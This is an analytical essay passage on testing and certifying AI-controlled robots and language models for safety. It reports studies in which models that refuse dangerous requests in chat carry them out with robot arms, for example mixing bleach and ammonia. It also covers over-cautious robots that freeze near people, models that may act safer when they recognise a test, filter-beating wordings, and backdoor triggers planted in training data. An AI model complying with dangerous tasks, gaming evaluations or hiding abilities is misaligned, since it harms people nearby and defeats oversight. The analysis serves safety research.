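*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of models that direct a robot through a whole task. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the model has to refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits and trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It also has to hold back tasks that the movement model probably can't do, and ask a human when an instruction is unclear.

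These are good things to test, but functional-safety engineers would try not to rely on the language model for them. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an approach that includes triggering low-level safety systems, such as collision avoidance, "when needed". If the robot relied only on the model to trigger them, it wouldn't stop for a person the model failed to detect. In Nvidia's car, emergency braking can act without waiting for the driving model, though it may depend on similar perception.

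### Refusing in text and acting with arms

While ASIMOV uses written questions to test what a model knows, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested how seven leading language models behave when controlling a two-armed robot. The five dangerous tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, dropping a lithium power bank into water, and pouring bleach and ammonia into the same cup.

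The models refused 73% of the time when the researchers asked for instructions in text, but only 19% of the time when the models controlled the simulated robot through camera images and gripper positions. Six of the models also controlled a real robot this way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

Missing information doesn't explain the difference. In one version, the researchers gave the models the same list of objects in both settings. The models refused the power-bank task in 68 of 70 samples when asked in text for a plan as the robot's controller, but never refused it when they controlled the simulated robot. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials on the real robot, then tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21.

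The study is small. Each task has only one wording, and another language model judged the simulated trials. Refusal is also a crude measure, because a robot that asked "Is this can pressurized?" would often be more useful than one that stopped. But the drop is so large that a developer can't treat a chatbot's safety results as evidence about the same model in a robot.

Too much caution can also be a problem. *LEASH* (2026) found that some models hesitate when people are near a real robot, although they work smoothly in similar simulated scenes. According to the paper, existing safeguards for language models weren't designed for three-dimensional space. A robot that freezes whenever someone walks past has the same drawback as a forklift whose scanner stops it inside a trailer.

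Conventional limits on movement don't solve this either. *Inspect Robots* (2026), an open framework for such tests, includes a guard that keeps every command within the arms' operating limits. The guard prevents a joint from bending too far, but it wouldn't stop an arm from setting a can on a hot burner, because that movement is well within those limits.

### Should language models have failure targets and safety cases?

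The best reason to apply functional-safety methods to language models is that a stated target gives outsiders something to check. If a company promises that its filter will miss at most one dangerous request in 10,000 and later raises the limit to one in 1,000, anyone can see that it has lowered its standard, whereas a company that promises only "strong safeguards" can weaken them without changing its wording. An independent assessor would also have no product of its own to launch, and so less reason to relax the standard to meet a deadline.

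A safety case would make the reasoning explicit. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the model can't do the harm, as with a robot too weak to hurt anyone. In a control argument, the developer relies on measures around the model, like the light beams on a press. In an alignment argument, the developer shows that the model is very unlikely to attempt the harm. Given the UK institute's results, OpenAI can't use the inability argument for hacking by its strongest released models, so it has to rely on control and alignment.

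One objection is that a language model has no operational design domain. A shuttle can stay on one campus in daylight, but people use a chatbot for tax returns, poetry and chemistry homework. Simkin and colleagues call this the main difficulty in assessing frontier models. They propose testing a model for a defined use and then technically restricting it to that use, which would lower its risk level from 5 to 4. This could work for a bank's customer-service assistant, but it would defeat the purpose of a general-purpose assistant. A developer can instead limit a safety claim by type of harm, for instance by claiming only that the model doesn't help amateurs make nerve agents.

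Adversarial users are a harder problem because the rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of later use, and attackers don't behave randomly. Suppose a filter blocks all of 300,000 test attacks, which supports a failure rate below one in 100,000. If someone then finds a wording that gets past the filter and posts it online, most of the next thousand people who copy it will succeed.

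A wording that reliably defeats a filter is like a systematic fault, which engineers manage with reviews, diverse safeguards and records rather than an hourly failure rate. These functional-safety methods apply to deliberate misuse much better than failure rates do. Failure rates still make sense for accidents, such as a robot mishandling an ordinary instruction.

The most serious objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. A car's brakes cannot detect a test, and Volkswagen's diesel engines responded to emissions tests only because people had programmed them to. Stelling and colleagues point out that advanced models might hide dangerous abilities or evade restrictions. Sun and colleagues note that a model that recognized a test would be more likely to refuse, so their robots might refuse even less in ordinary use.

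A model that behaves more safely when it recognizes a test would undermine the statistics. Suppose it completes 60,000 hours of tests without a serious failure but recognizes 90% of those hours as tests. Only the other 6,000 hours are evidence about normal use. They support a rate of at most one failure per 2,000 hours, rather than one per 20,000, and the developer may not know which hours they were.

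Safety cases are still worth making, but the developer has to address the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and support the answer, for example by comparing the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in service. Topan and colleagues already require something similar for simulators. The developer has to document each tool's intended use, assumptions and limits, show that its results match reality, and conclude whether it is suitable for the claim. A red-team test of a language model could come with the same documentation, including which attackers it imitates and how easily the model could recognize it as a test.

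### What Halos lacks

Halos has an advantage against a badly behaved model because an independent emergency brake can stop the car whether the dangerous path came from a mistake, a poisoned dataset or an unintended goal. This is a control argument, and it doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals.

But the published evaluation framework includes no tests in which someone deliberately manipulates the driving model. Topan and colleagues look for malfunctions, difficult surroundings and known weaknesses of the system. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of threats to robot models, cites work on attacks hidden in images and on poisoned training data that plants a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only in response to a trigger.

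If an attacker poisoned a car's training footage so that the model ignored any pedestrian standing next to a particular sticker, the fleet could still drive 60,000 hours without a serious conflict because nobody on those roads had put up the sticker. The statistics would be correct for ordinary traffic, but they wouldn't measure the risk from an attacker who chooses where to put the sticker. The modular stack might still detect the pedestrian, unless its developers had trained it on the same footage. Cybersecurity assessments help keep attackers away from the data, but they don't show whether a finished model contains a backdoor.

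In a post about AI agents, Nvidia discusses related risks in language models, such as "goal misalignment" and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model processes. Alpamayo 1.5 accepts written prompts, so injection is a plausible concern there too. Deliberate deception seems much less likely in a compact driving model than in GPT-6 Astra. But robot developers have begun to use general models like Astra as controllers. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested language models on a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. Robot safety programs will increasingly have to deal with the models that language-model developers worry about.

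Halos also lacks a published test for harmful instructions. Its functions for robots mainly detect people and stop the machine. If a household robot put a can of compressed air on a burner while nobody was within 3 meters, a function based on distance would not intervene. Nvidia runs a leaderboard that ranks robot policies by how many tasks they complete. Cosmos3-Edge-Policy, which controls a robot directly, scored between 15% and 27% in three groups of tasks. This kind of scoring would count putting a screwdriver in a toaster as a success, so Nvidia needs a separate score for dangerous tasks.

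Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one way to look for such failures before a robot is used in a kitchen. The researchers used a video model to generate scenes that might lead a robot policy into unsafe behavior, and checked the method against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Nvidia could do the same with Cosmos, but it would first need to adjust the content filters to allow the scenes such a test requires, including those with knives, flames and injured people.
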